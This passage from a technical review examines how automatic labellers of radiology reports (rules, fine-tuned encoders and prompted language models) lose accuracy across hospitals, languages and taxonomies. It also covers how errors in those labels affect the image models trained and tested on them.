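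The second study, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Disease Labeling in CT Radiology Reports* (Garcia-Alcoser, GhojoghNejad and colleagues, 2025), compared the rules with RadBERT, an encoder for radiology text, and three open models prompted without examples. On 12,197 Duke reports, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B had the highest agreement of any pair (median Cohen's kappa 0.87). Two models can agree and both be wrong, so the researchers also used a hand-labelled set, on which Gemma had a macro-F1 of 0.82, Llama 0.79 and the rules 0.64.

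The rules had scored 0.94 on hand-labelled reports in the first study. Both sets of reports came from Duke, so a change of hospital can't have caused the 30-point fall. If the rules stayed much the same, the choice of reports or the annotators' instructions must have changed the result. Llama's score also fell, from 0.89 to 0.79.

Garcia-Alcoser, GhojoghNejad and colleagues tested the models externally on CT-RATE, a public collection of 25,692 chest CT scans with reports. *Development of a Large-Scale Dataset of Chest Computed Tomography Reports in Japanese* identifies the source as Istanbul Medipol University Mega Hospital. The reports are therefore from another country, and the published English versions are translations from Turkish. Llama scored 0.91 on these reports and Gemma scored 0.89.

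Both models scored higher in Istanbul than at Duke, but the Istanbul test covered only the lungs and pleura, while the Duke average also included the abdominal organs. The result is still good evidence that a prompt can work on reports from a hospital with different patients and reporting habits. It provides little evidence about labelling Turkish reports, because the models read English translations, which may already have resolved some ambiguous phrases.

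Another complication is that a fine-tuned text encoder extracted CT-RATE's own labels from the reports, according to the dataset's paper, *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*. Scores against those labels therefore measure agreement with another automated labeller. Its labels did agree well with radiologists in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), with an F1 of 93.8% on 100 reports.

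Garcia-Alcoser, GhojoghNejad and colleagues attribute the differences in performance mainly to labelling practices, especially for atelectasis (collapsed lung). Radiologists often mention a small area of it at the bottom of a CT scan in passing, and one annotator may count it as a disease while another ignores it. They conclude that a yes-or-no label can't capture everything in the report's wording. They give no score for RadBERT in the abstract, so readers can't tell from it whether a trained encoder would have done better or worse than the prompted models in Istanbul.

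CT-RATE reports have since gone through a second translation. The Japanese project machine-translated 22,778 of them from English to train a labeller, and radiologists corrected the translations of another 150 for testing. Those 150 reports test whether a model can handle Japanese medical vocabulary, but they still follow the habits of radiologists in Istanbul.

### Incidental findings at a second London hospital

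A PET-CT scan, widely used in cancer care, combines a CT scan with a map of where the body takes up a radioactive tracer. It often reveals something unrelated to the cancer, such as a bulging aorta. Barlow, Chicklore and colleagues (2025), in *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction from [18F]fluorodeoxyglucose PET-CT radiology reports*, trained a model to search lung cancer patients' reports for incidental findings that need treatment or monitoring.

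Barlow and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,999 reports from the PET centre at Guy's and St Thomas' in London. As in MOSAIC, they trained low-rank adapters on a 4-bit copy of the model. The model first copies out the sentences that describe actionable findings, then decides whether the report contains any. They trained it three times with different random seeds and tested each version on reports from the same centre and from the Royal Free Hospital, also in London.

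| | Guy's and St Thomas' | Royal Free |
|---|---|---|
| Test reports | 250 | 460 |
| Reports with an actionable finding | 42% | 62% |
| Average length in tokens | 406 | 570 |
| Actionable sentences per report | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Macro-F1 for whole reports | 0.917 | 0.790 |
| F1 for sentences | 0.754 | 0.522 |

In their discussion, Barlow and colleagues give the whole-report scores as 0.925 and 0.812. These figures may come from one of the three training runs, since both lie within the confidence intervals around the averages in the table. The drop is 11 points by the figures in the discussion and 13 by those in the table.

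Barlow and colleagues say the scores understate the model's practical value at both hospitals, partly because the scoring penalises differences in sentence boundaries. A copied sentence counts as correct only if it matches the annotated one, apart from spaces, punctuation and numbers at either end. In one case the model left out the words "other findings" at the start of a sentence, and this counted as both a missed sentence and a false one. Barlow and colleagues don't estimate how much of the drop such errors explain. They should explain almost none of the drop for whole reports, because a report counts as positive however its sentences are divided.

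Barlow and colleagues also suggest that writing style played a part, again without measuring it. Radiologists at Guy's and St Thomas' put the most important findings first, while those at the Royal Free work from head to legs. The Royal Free reports are also longer, and Barlow and colleagues suspect that longer reports are harder for language models, as they are for people.

The higher share of positive reports at the Royal Free explains very little of the drop in macro-F1. If the model had kept its home rates of missed findings and false alarms there, its macro-F1 would have been about 0.906, only one point below its home score. Invalid output doesn't explain the drop either, since the best set-up had to retry at most one Royal Free report per run.

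The published accuracy and average recall imply that the model missed about 79 of the 286 positive Royal Free reports and raised only about 17 false alarms among the other 174. Its recall for positive reports fell from 0.89 to 0.72, while its false-alarm rate rose from 6% to about 10%. Barlow and colleagues blame the lower score on an increase in false positives and worry that doctors will tire of needless alerts, but a doctor relying on the system at the Royal Free should worry more about the findings it misses.

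The model could have missed some reports because the training and test labels reflected different judgements about what is actionable. The guidelines counted severe emphysema but not mild or moderate emphysema, which is common in lung cancer patients, and other findings required similar judgements. One physician labelled all the training reports, while two labelled the Royal Free reports, with a kappa of 0.75 before they settled their disagreements. If the second physician persuaded the first to include more findings, the model would miss them even if it classified findings exactly as it was trained to.

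Barlow and colleagues found in early experiments that putting examples in the prompt did not work well for this task, so they tested only fine-tuned models at the Royal Free. The study therefore can't show whether a prompted model would have performed better there.

### From children's CT to adults' CT and X-rays

A labeller can also lose accuracy within one hospital if the patients or the type of scan change. In *Neural classification of Norwegian radiology reports*, Dahl, Rama and colleagues (2021) trained three small models to identify whether a report described anything abnormal, using CT reports for patients under 20 at Akershus University Hospital. They tested the models on other children's reports, then on 1,000 CT reports and 1,000 chest X-ray reports for adults.

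These results are for a convolutional network, which detects informative sequences of a few words and was the best model on the children's reports. The last column is a new calculation of what F1 would be if 45% of the reports in each set were abnormal, as in the children's set.

| Reports | Abnormal | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | F1 at 45% abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's CT | 45% | 0.943 | 7% | 0.930 | 0.93 |
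| Adults' CT | 71% | 0.890 | 13% | 0.917 | 0.87 |
| Adults' chest X-ray | 66% | 0.860 | 6% | 0.908 | 0.89 |

F1 fell by only one or two points, and Dahl and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general concept of abnormality. That is broadly fair, but a larger share of the adult reports were abnormal, which raised the adult scores. The network missed abnormal reports about twice as often on adults' CT as on children's, and wrongly flagged normal ones almost twice as often. If the share of abnormal reports had been the same as in the children's set, its F1 would have dropped by six points instead of one.

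Dahl and colleagues wanted to use the models to estimate how often scans reveal something, which helps a hospital judge whether it is exposing patients to radiation unnecessarily. The network estimated 47% for children's CT (the true figure was 45%), 67% for adults' CT (71%) and 59% for adults' X-rays (66%). The wording differed little between the children's and adults' reports, since words from the children's training reports made up 95% of the text in both adult sets.

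## Why accuracy changes when a labeller moves

The Norwegian network's F1 fell by one point on adults' CT reports, but it would have fallen by six if abnormal reports had been no more common among adults than among children. Nearly every experiment so far mixes the effect of prevalence with the effects of changes in labelling rules, wording or language. Which kind of labeller performs better also depends on the size of the models tested and whether the prompt included local examples.

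### How common the finding is

Precision depends on how common a finding is, even if the labeller reads every report equally well. If a share p of reports contain the finding, and the labeller has recall r and wrongly marks a share f of the other reports, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Take a labeller with a recall (or sensitivity) of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98, which means that f is 0.02. These are its results on 10,000 reports:

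| | Finding in 10% of reports | Finding in 1% of reports |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cases found | 950 | 95 |
| False alarms | 180 | 198 |
| Precision | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.48 |

F1 nearly halves although the labeller has not changed. It falls much less for common findings. Pleural effusion, for example, is positive in 40.3% of the Stanford studies and 23.3% of the Boston ones, and this labeller's F1 would fall only from 0.96 to 0.94 between them. The effect is largest for less common findings such as fractures and pneumothorax, and macro-F1 gives these the same weight as any other finding.

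A change in prevalence can also reverse the ranking of two labellers. Suppose a second, more cautious labeller has a recall of 0.80 but wrongly marks only 0.2% of reports. When 10% of reports contain the finding, its F1 score is slightly lower than the first labeller's, at 0.88 compared with 0.89. When 1% do, its score is much higher, at 0.80 compared with 0.48. A test set enriched with rare findings, like the 687 Boston reports, can therefore favour a labeller that would raise too many false alarms in everyday use.

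The calculation assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, but they rarely do. At the Royal Free Hospital, the London model missed a larger share of the positive reports than it had at its original site, and wrongly flagged a larger share of the negative ones.

### Rules in the weights and rules in the prompt

A fine-tuned labeller learns its rules from the training labels. CheXbert accepts no instructions, so a hospital cannot tell it that a stable heart now counts as present. The best argument for prompting when the taxonomy changes is that a hospital can write the new rule into the prompt. Taxonomy matters a great deal, since nearly three-quarters of the fall in Yu and colleagues' status score occurred between two sets of reports from the same Boston hospital, labelled under different rules.

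However, people can only write down the rules they know. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) examined 34 test sets, none of them chosen for radiology, on which the prompted model Jev scored below a published method. On 18 of them, the main cause of the lower score was an annotation convention that wasn't clear from the label's name. In one set, Jev interpreted "Incitement to Violence" literally and applied it to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. The count of 18 is approximate because a language model drafted these diagnoses and an author checked them with only fair-to-good agreement (kappa 0.67). A trained model can learn such a convention from examples even if nobody has stated it.

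Prompted models don't always follow a rule stated in the prompt. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) swapped the definitions of labels in the prompt, so that a name such as "rally" came with another label's definition. On the dataset containing "rally", the models' answers matched the original meaning 56% of the time and the new definition 11% of the time. Answers also matched the original meanings more often on the other two datasets, by 21% to 13% and 30% to 3%.

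Fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B matched the original meanings 5 to 29 percentage points more often than the base versions did, but followed the new definitions about as often.

Swapping definitions outright is a harsh test, since a hospital is more likely to widen or narrow a category. Models do respond to those changes. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), narrow definitions led models to under-predict a label by 7% to 12%, and broad ones led them to over-predict by 9% to 13%. Their average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whether or not the definition matched the annotators', so high confidence does not indicate that the prompt contains the right definition.

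MOSAIC fits this pattern. After training on reports from other countries, it did very badly on absent findings in Danish reports, although Schiavone and colleagues' prompt explained the code for absent findings. Martin and Roger (2026) describe the same kind of failure in other classifiers in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* Their fine-tuned models stopped following the prompt when the task changed completely but the type of text stayed the same. Mixing general instruction-following examples into the training reduced the problem. The published training recipes for MOSAIC and ChestPheNoT include no such examples, and adding them would take little effort.

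### What narrow training does to general knowledge

A pretrained network already treats many different phrasings as equivalent, but training it on one hospital's reports can weaken that equivalence. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known explanation. The paper divides a network into a feature extractor, which turns the input into useful features, and a "head", which turns those features into an answer.

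In an invented example of this mechanism, x₁ counts the phrases in a report that the home hospital uses for an effusion, and x₂ counts those that only another hospital uses. The network has learned in pretraining that the two kinds of phrase mean the same thing, so its single feature is x₁ + x₂. The head multiplies this feature by a number v, which starts at 0. The correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and every training report has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

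If training changes only the head, v rises to 2 and the output is correct at both hospitals. If training changes everything, v and the weight on x₁ grow together until their product is 2, when v is about 1.25 and the weight is about 1.60. The weight on x₂ stays at 1 because no training report contains those phrases. Both methods score perfectly at the home hospital, but after full training a report from the other hospital gets an output of 1.25 instead of 2.

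Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. For two-layer linear networks with good pretrained features and a random or zero head, they prove that the error is present throughout training, so stopping early doesn't remove it. They also tested image classifiers on ten distribution shifts. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on data from the training distribution and 59.3% on shifted data, while training only the head gave 82.9% and 66.2%. Training the head first and then the whole network was best on both, with 85.7% and 68.9%, because the features change little when the head is already good. In the invented example, v would already be 2 before full fine-tuning, so nothing else would change.

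The accuracy lost through full fine-tuning depends on how much the new data differ from the training data. Full fine-tuning did better than training the head alone on the two test sets built to resemble the training images closely. By analogy, distortion from fine-tuning should reduce accuracy less when a labeller moves between two American hospitals than when it moves between Boston and Denmark.

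CheXbert matches the theory's assumptions fairly well, since its 14 classifiers started from random weights. Fine-tuned generative models match them less well. They keep their pretrained output layer, and their low-rank adapters usually start with the matrix B at zero, as *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) notes. Training therefore begins from exactly the pretrained model, a case the proof doesn't cover.

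Recent experiments on language models support part of the account. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on statements about the geography of cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. The training questions used cities from the Americas or from the rest of the world, but never both, and the test questions mixed them.

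The median model reached an accuracy of 0.89 on the familiar questions. Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and models that failed on these could do as well on the familiar ones as models that succeeded. Models whose weights changed less during fine-tuning tended to generalise better (r = −0.40). The task is artificial, but it gives one reason why MedGemma-4B could have the best Boston score in the MOSAIC experiment and rank only sixth elsewhere.

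Reinforcement learning may undo some of the damage. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on a card game and tested them on a variant with changed rules. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised an 11-billion-parameter Llama model's score on the variant from 9.0% to 15.4%, but it couldn't restore the performance of models that had been fine-tuned too much. This is consistent with the results for ChestPheNoT, which gained from reinforcement learning at the NIH but not on its original Boston test.

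Too little change can also hurt accuracy. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to judge answers, and the version whose features changed moderately did best on new data. Holding the features closer to the original stopped the model from learning the task.

None of the radiology experiments measured features before and after training, so they provide only indirect evidence that serious damage is uncommon. The models usually gained more from learning the task than they lost through any forgetting. Schiavone and colleagues tested nine models on four test sets from outside Boston. Fine-tuning on Boston reports lowered the zero-shot score in only four of the 36 combinations, all of them on Danish reports, by one to four points. Training on the English half of PadChest-GR raised scores on the Spanish half.

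### Comparing methods at the same model size

CheXbert has 110 million parameters, and Llama 2 70B has more than 600 times as many. If Llama 2 performs better at a new hospital, the reason could be its size, its far broader pretraining or the use of a prompt. Earlier research on other kinds of text had the same problem, because it concluded that prompting generalises better than fine-tuning after comparing a fine-tuned model of 350 million parameters with a prompted GPT-3 about 500 times larger.

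In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared fine-tuning and prompting on models of the same size. They gave seven OPT models, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion weights, 16 labelled examples each, either in the prompt or as training data. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. To catch models that rely on matching words, the out-of-distribution test used pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning, such as "the doctor saw the lawyer" and "the lawyer saw the doctor".

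At equal model size, fine-tuning matched or beat prompting in all but one comparison. When models were trained on the smaller of two datasets, fine-tuning led by 12 points at 6.7 billion weights and 11 points at 13 billion, but trailed by two at 30 billion. With the larger dataset, it led by nine points at 6.7 billion and eight at 13 billion, and tied at 30 billion. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning also does better at 30 billion, but that appears to depend on using the out-of-distribution test itself to choose which version of each trained model to keep. Low-rank adapters worked about as well as changing every weight.

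These results are a limited guide to report labelling. The prompted OPT models often scored close to what a program would get by always giving the most common answer, so fine-tuning was compared with a weak baseline. The labels also kept the same meaning between training and test, so the experiment tested the models on new wording but not on a new taxonomy, where a prompt should have its biggest advantage.

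Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave it the same invented facts either as training data or in the prompt, then asked questions that required reversing them. A model trained on "B's mother is A", for example, may be unable to say who A's son is. On one such dataset, the model was almost always right with the facts in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning.

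Fine-tuning caught up with prompting, and sometimes beat it, when Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out rephrasings of the facts and inferences from them, and added these to the training data. Recalling facts is a different task from labelling a report in front of the model, but similar methods have helped labellers. Back-translation improved CheXbert, and adding English translations to 80 Danish reports raised a labeller's score by four points.

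### Eleven fine-tuned models at two Colombian hospitals

The best evidence on size comes from psychiatry. In *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 11 open models to identify symptoms and other concepts, such as hopelessness or delusions, using 1,477 Spanish-language notes from a psychiatric hospital in Manizales. They tested the models on 358 notes from the same hospital and 309 from another in the department of Antioquia.

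The language, the list of concepts, the labelling rules and even the annotators were the same at both hospitals. That leaves wording and case mix as the main differences, along with the sections of the notes, which weren't quite the same. Macro-F1 over 97 concepts fell for every model, by between 0.02 (Mixtral-8x7B) and 0.16 (Qwen2.5-7B). These are averages by size:

| Size of model | Number of models | F1 at the home hospital | F1 at the second hospital | Loss |
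|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 billion | 4 | 0.810 | 0.680 | 0.130 |
| 12–14 billion | 2 | 0.835 | 0.770 | 0.065 |
| 24–70 billion | 5 | 0.846 | 0.802 | 0.044 |

The smallest models were less than four points behind the largest at the original hospital, but 12 points behind at the second. The rank correlation between model size and the drop in accuracy was −0.91. Within model families, larger models also mostly lost less accuracy, although Qwen2.5-32B lost more than Qwen2.5-14B.

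Most of the loss was in recall. In the 7–8 billion parameter group, recall fell from 0.78 to 0.63 and precision from 0.88 to 0.81. This pattern would fit models that had learned the first hospital's phrases and missed other ways of saying the same thing. Training on narrower text also seems to have hurt accuracy. Mistral-small lost 0.05 after training on real notes and 0.08 after training on synthetic notes, which another model had written around phrases from the first hospital.

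Radiology results show the same pattern. Barlow and colleagues' London model, which has 8 billion weights, lost 13 points at its second hospital. On present findings, ChestPheNoT's 0.5B version scored 4.6 points lower at the NIH than on its original Boston test. The 1.5B version scored 2.9 points lower, and the 3B version scored slightly higher.

Frydman-Gani and colleagues also found that every fine-tuned model scored higher at the second hospital than the same model did with zero-shot prompting. They didn't define the concepts in the zero-shot prompts or test few-shot prompts there, so the study doesn't show how well a careful prompt would have worked at that hospital.

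### Who gets to see local reports

Few-shot prompting often gives a model access to local reports, an advantage separate from prompting itself. In the studies by Dorfner and colleagues and by Schiavone and colleagues, the prompt examples came from the dataset under test, while the trained labellers had seen no local reports. Dorfner and colleagues also used a development set to decide how to choose the examples.

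The MOSAIC experiment provides an estimate of this advantage. For the four models with at least 12 billion weights, three local examples raised the average score outside Boston by 1.5 to 3.3 points over zero-shot prompting. Training on Boston reports raised it by about as much, 1.3 to 3.5 points.

Local examples help more in some settings than in others. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) found that adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 23.9 points on news articles but only 3.4 points on legal text, and lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on both.

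Examples from elsewhere might work nearly as well as local ones for a large model. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), small models lost up to 36% of their accuracy when the examples came from a different dataset than the test, while the largest lost almost none. None of the radiology studies covered here tried putting Boston examples in a prompt for Danish reports, which would show how much of the three-shot gain depends on the examples being local.

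Fine-tuning can use local labels too. Lin and colleagues trained a small encoder on 32 reports from the medical centre where they tested it, and it still worked when the training reports dated from 2008–2014 and the test reports from 2015–2017. A fair comparison of fine-tuning and prompting would use the same local reports and base model for both. A small local sample could also help in choosing between versions of a fine-tuned model. Mosbach and colleagues used 50 labelled examples from the new setting to identify which versions generalised well. Fifty reports could be enough to do this for common findings, but would contain too few cases of a rare one.

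### The main experiments compared

Prompted models won most clearly against small, older networks. When both methods used the same base model, fine-tuning usually matched or beat prompting, although many of the prompts were simple. Scores in the table are F1 unless marked otherwise, and only scores in the same row can be meaningfully compared.

| Experiment | Trained labeller | Prompted model | What changed | Local information in the prompt | Which led |
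|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorfner and colleagues, Massachusetts General | CheXbert, 110M | 7B to 72B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | hospital | none in zero-shot runs, four examples in few-shot runs | prompted, 0.905–0.975 zero-shot against 0.885 (accuracy) |
| Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues, NIH | CheXbert, 110M | MAPLEZ, 70B | hospital and taxonomy for CheXbert | wording developed on 100 NIH reports | about level, 0.914 prompted and 0.906 trained |
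| Schiavone and colleagues, four test sets outside Boston | 3B to 70B | the same models | hospital, taxonomy and, in three sets, language | three examples | about level; trained led when the prompt had no examples |
| Yu and colleagues, NIH | ChestPheNoT, 3B | Qwen2.5, 72B | hospital and taxonomy | one example, the same for every test set | trained, 84.6 against 81.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues, Boston | recurrent network | GPT-4 | hospital | unclear | prompted, with 0.969 |
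| Frydman-Gani and colleagues, Antioquia | 7B to 70B | the same models | hospital | none | trained, for all 11 models |
| Mosbach and colleagues, sentence pairs | OPT, 125M to 30B | the same models | type of sentence | none; 16 examples from the home dataset | trained or level at most sizes |
| Barlow and colleagues, Royal Free | Llama 3.1, 8B | not tested | hospital | | trained only, from 0.917 to 0.790 |
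| Moassefi and colleagues, three hospitals using Llama 3.1 | not tested | 70B | hospital | none | prompted only, 0.904–0.936 (accuracy) |
| Zhang and colleagues, China | not tested | Qwen3, 14B | hospital and language | none | prompted only, from 0.988 to 0.969 (accuracy) |

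## What labelling errors at a new hospital do, and how to find them

Every labeller compared above makes mistakes at a new hospital, and the hospital rarely has gold labels to check against. An image model can learn well from labels with many scattered errors, but far fewer errors concentrated in one group of images can ruin its results for that group. A language model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which labels are wrong. Disagreement between different models is a better guide, but someone still has to read a sample of local reports.

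### Training image models on automatic labels

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues trained X-ray classifiers on the Boston images, using labels from several labellers. They tested the classifiers on four sets of images that radiologists had labelled by eye, three of them from outside the Boston collection. These are the average AUROCs:

| Training labels | AUROC |
|---|---|
| CheXpert rules | 0.899 |
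| Medical-Diff-VQA, another rule-based labeller | 0.905 |
| CheXbert | 0.912 |
| MAPLEZ, simplified | 0.915 |
| MAPLEZ, full | 0.923 |

The full MAPLEZ labels beat CheXbert's by 1.1 points, but most of the gain comes from information that CheXbert doesn't provide. The full version also gives the classifier each finding's probability and location, and ignores findings that the radiologist only called stable. The simplified version, which omits the probabilities, locations and prompt synonyms, leads CheXbert by 0.3 points. It also counts stable findings as present, so 0.3 may understate the value of better presence labels.

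Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues used GPT-4o to label German reports on X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb (*Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, 2026). They trained classifiers on images and labels from University Hospital Aachen, then tested them there and on 300 patients per body part from University Hospital Cologne. A medical student, supervised by a radiologist, corrected the test labels.

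GPT-4o got 98.1% to 99.0% of individual labels right. But each report had 25 to 29 labels, and GPT-4o got all of them right in only 71% to 86% of reports. Accuracy was similar at the two hospitals except on thumb reports, where the error rate was 1.0% in Aachen and 1.9% in Cologne.

The elbow classifier's average AUROC was 0.80 in Aachen and 0.79 in Cologne. The thumb classifier's published scores average about 0.75 in Aachen and 0.67 in Cologne. AUROC didn't differ significantly between the hospitals for any single finding, but many findings had fewer than 50 cases. GPT-4o's mistakes on Cologne reports can't explain the lower thumb score there, because the classifiers were trained only on Aachen labels. Kreutzer and colleagues didn't train a classifier on human labels for comparison, so the study can't show how much GPT-4o's mistakes in Aachen affected the classifiers' performance.

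They trained each classifier twice, once counting uncertain findings as present and once as absent, and found no significant difference. The test was weak because GPT-4o had marked only 765 of about 151,000 training and validation labels as uncertain, so the two versions learned from almost identical data. GPT-4o also missed many hedges, detecting 71 of 125 in the Aachen test reports and 76 of 113 in the Cologne reports.

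### Scattered and concentrated errors

Scattered errors do limited harm for a simple reason. Suppose a labeller misses a share m of true cases and wrongly marks a share f of the others, whatever the image looks like. If an image has probability p of showing the finding, the probability that its label is positive is

(1 − m)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − m − f)p

The chance of a positive label rises with p as long as m + f is below 1. With m = 0.20 and f = 0.05, an image with p = 0.9 gets a positive label 72.5% of the time, and one with p = 0.1 gets it 12.5% of the time. A classifier trained on enough of these labels will still rank the images correctly, but its probabilities will be off. Label errors do more harm when the dataset is small. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (2024), a review, cites a study in which flipping 2% of labels at random significantly affected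 accuracy on chest X-rays.

The argument fails if the error rate depends on something visible in the image. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues tested this in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), using a network that classified mammograms as dense or non-dense. They deliberately mislabelled 30% of the patients in one of the dense categories, only within a chosen group of images.

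When the wrong labels were in a random third of the dataset, the network's sensitivity for that third hardly changed, from 0.916 to 0.910. When they were in images from Fujifilm machines, sensitivity for those images fell from 0.923 to 0.750. Fujifilm images made up only 2.7% of the dataset, so the larger drop took fewer than a tenth as many wrong labels as the random third. Results for the other two manufacturers barely changed.

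A network can identify the manufacturer from the image, so it could learn the mistake as a rule for Fujifilm images. The same could happen if a labeller misreads one hospital's reports and the network can recognise that hospital's images. The average score over all hospitals might still look fine.

Correct validation labels prevented much of the damage when the errors were in the labels of images from Hologic machines, which produced 89% of the images. Stanley and colleagues used validation images to set the threshold above which the network calls tissue dense. With correct validation labels, sensitivity for Hologic images was 0.898, close to the 0.915 of a network trained without errors. Sensitivity was 0.518 when the validation labels contained the same errors as the training labels. A hospital that can't correct its training labels can still gain a lot by hand-labelling the smaller validation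 set.

### One unreliable label in CT-RATE

The labels for the chest CT reports from Istanbul in CT-RATE are a real example of concentrated errors. For *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, radiologists checked the original labels for 18 findings on 100 random reports. The labels had an accuracy of 97.6%, a sensitivity of 96.3% and a specificity of 97.7%.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 label 24,434 of the reports. Its labels differed from the originals in 0.4% to 7.3% of reports for 17 findings, and in 20.6% for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes). Radiologists who reviewed samples of the disagreements agreed with GPT-5.4's label in 91 of 99 lymphadenopathy cases and 72 of 97 cases involving other findings.

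Some of the original labels counted any mention of small lymph nodes as lymphadenopathy. The published agreement statistics imply that one set of labels marks lymphadenopathy in about 27% of reports and the other in about 7%, and the examples suggest that the original set is the one with the higher rate. If so, about two-thirds of its positive labels for this finding are wrong. A researcher who used them to select patients with enlarged lymph nodes would mostly get patients whose reports don't describe any. Yet these errors lower the average accuracy across 18 findings by only about one percentage point.

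### Testing an image model against automatic labels

Hospitals can also use report labels to check an image model they have bought. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated the effect of errors in those labels. If 1,000 of 10,000 images show a finding, a labeller with perfect sensitivity and 90% specificity marks all 1,000 as positive, plus 900 of the images without the finding.

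A perfect image model would correctly reject those 900, but the comparison counts them as misses. The model's sensitivity appears to be 1,000/1,900, or about 53%. That is simply the labeller's precision, which falls as a finding becomes rarer. With a specificity of 95%, the apparent sensitivity would be 69%. (The abstract pairs 95% with the figure of 53%, but the results section and the arithmetic both give 90%.)

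Labelling errors can also make an image model look better than it is. In another simulation, the model's true sensitivity and specificity were both 80%, the labeller's were both 90%, and 30% of the images showed the finding. The model's apparent sensitivity could range from 62% to 82%, and its apparent specificity from 74% to 95%. The highest figures occur when the model and the labeller make the same mistakes, which is a real risk if the model was trained on that labeller's output. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a similar warning about models that learn a dataset's mistakes and then score well against equally flawed test labels.

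### Missed patients and false alarms

Vong, Rizer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated identification of incidental hepatic steatosis on Emergency Department imaging*, looked for fatty liver in CT reports from five emergency departments. Emergency doctors often set this finding aside to deal with something more urgent. When labels decide which patients a doctor contacts, a patient whose report is missed could lose a chance of early treatment, while a false alarm takes up a doctor's time and may lead to an unnecessary test.

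Vong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on a sample chosen to include 100 reports with fatty liver and 100 without. GPT-3.5 found 99.4% of the cases and wrongly flagged 7.1% of the other reports. GPT-4o found 97.5% of the cases and raised no false alarms. Because half the sample described fatty liver, the alerts look more reliable than they would be in practice. In the sample, 93.5% of GPT-3.5's alerts were right, but only 61% would be if 10% of reports described fatty liver. GPT-4o could also have a true false-alarm rate of about 3% and still raise none in 100 negative reports. At that rate, and with fatty liver in 10% of reports, about one in five of its alerts would be wrong.

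Only 13 of the 200 patients had a follow-up visit to a liver or digestive clinic. Vong and colleagues didn't test whether automatic alerts would raise that number.

A second pass can reduce false alarms. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025) tested this on a related task, finding mistakes in 1,000 radiology reports. Using separate steps to extract the relevant text and verify each alert cut the number of reports that a person had to review from 192 to 88. The system found about as many real mistakes as before, at half the cost. But verifying alerts can't recover findings that the first pass missed, and missed findings were the London model's main problem at the Royal Free Hospital.

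### Confidence, repeated runs and disagreement

Language models usually report high confidence whether or not they are right. When Vong and colleagues asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 4, GPT-4o gave a 4 for the reports it got wrong. The models in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) mostly rated their confidence 5 out of 5. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the highest correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.124, which is close to zero.

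The probability that a model assigns to the words of its answer is more informative than the confidence it states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that these probabilities were significantly more likely to exceed 80% for correct answers than for wrong ones, while stated confidence was above 80% for both. The test used exam questions, not reports, but Yang and colleagues' 2026 models also became much more accurate on text tasks when the researchers set aside the least confident answers.

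Neither experiment tested whether probabilities still identify errors when a hospital's labelling rules differ from the model's. A low probability can flag an ambiguous sentence, but a model that counts every small lymph node as lymphadenopathy could give that label a high probability each time.

Running the same model again reveals few of its errors. Vong and colleagues ran each model ten times on every report. GPT-3.5 misread eight reports, GPT-4 four and GPT-4o three, and on average each model got the reports it misread wrong in 8.3 to 9.5 of the ten runs. A majority vote would have kept nearly all the mistakes. The researchers set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible, so a different setting might have made the runs disagree more often. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) likewise found that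 repeating one model barely changed its agreement with human reviewers, while combining different models improved it.

On the 100 random CT-RATE reports, a majority vote of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 had a macro-F1 of 96.0%, compared with 94.5% to 95.1% for the models individually. This small gain could be due to chance. Comparing GPT-5.4's labels with the original labels was more useful for finding errors. The two differed on 3.6% of all labels. Applying the radiologists' verdicts to those disagreements suggests that about 2.8% of the original labels were wrong, close to the 2.4% error rate in the random sample. Both estimates are rough, but most of the errors were probably among the disagreements.

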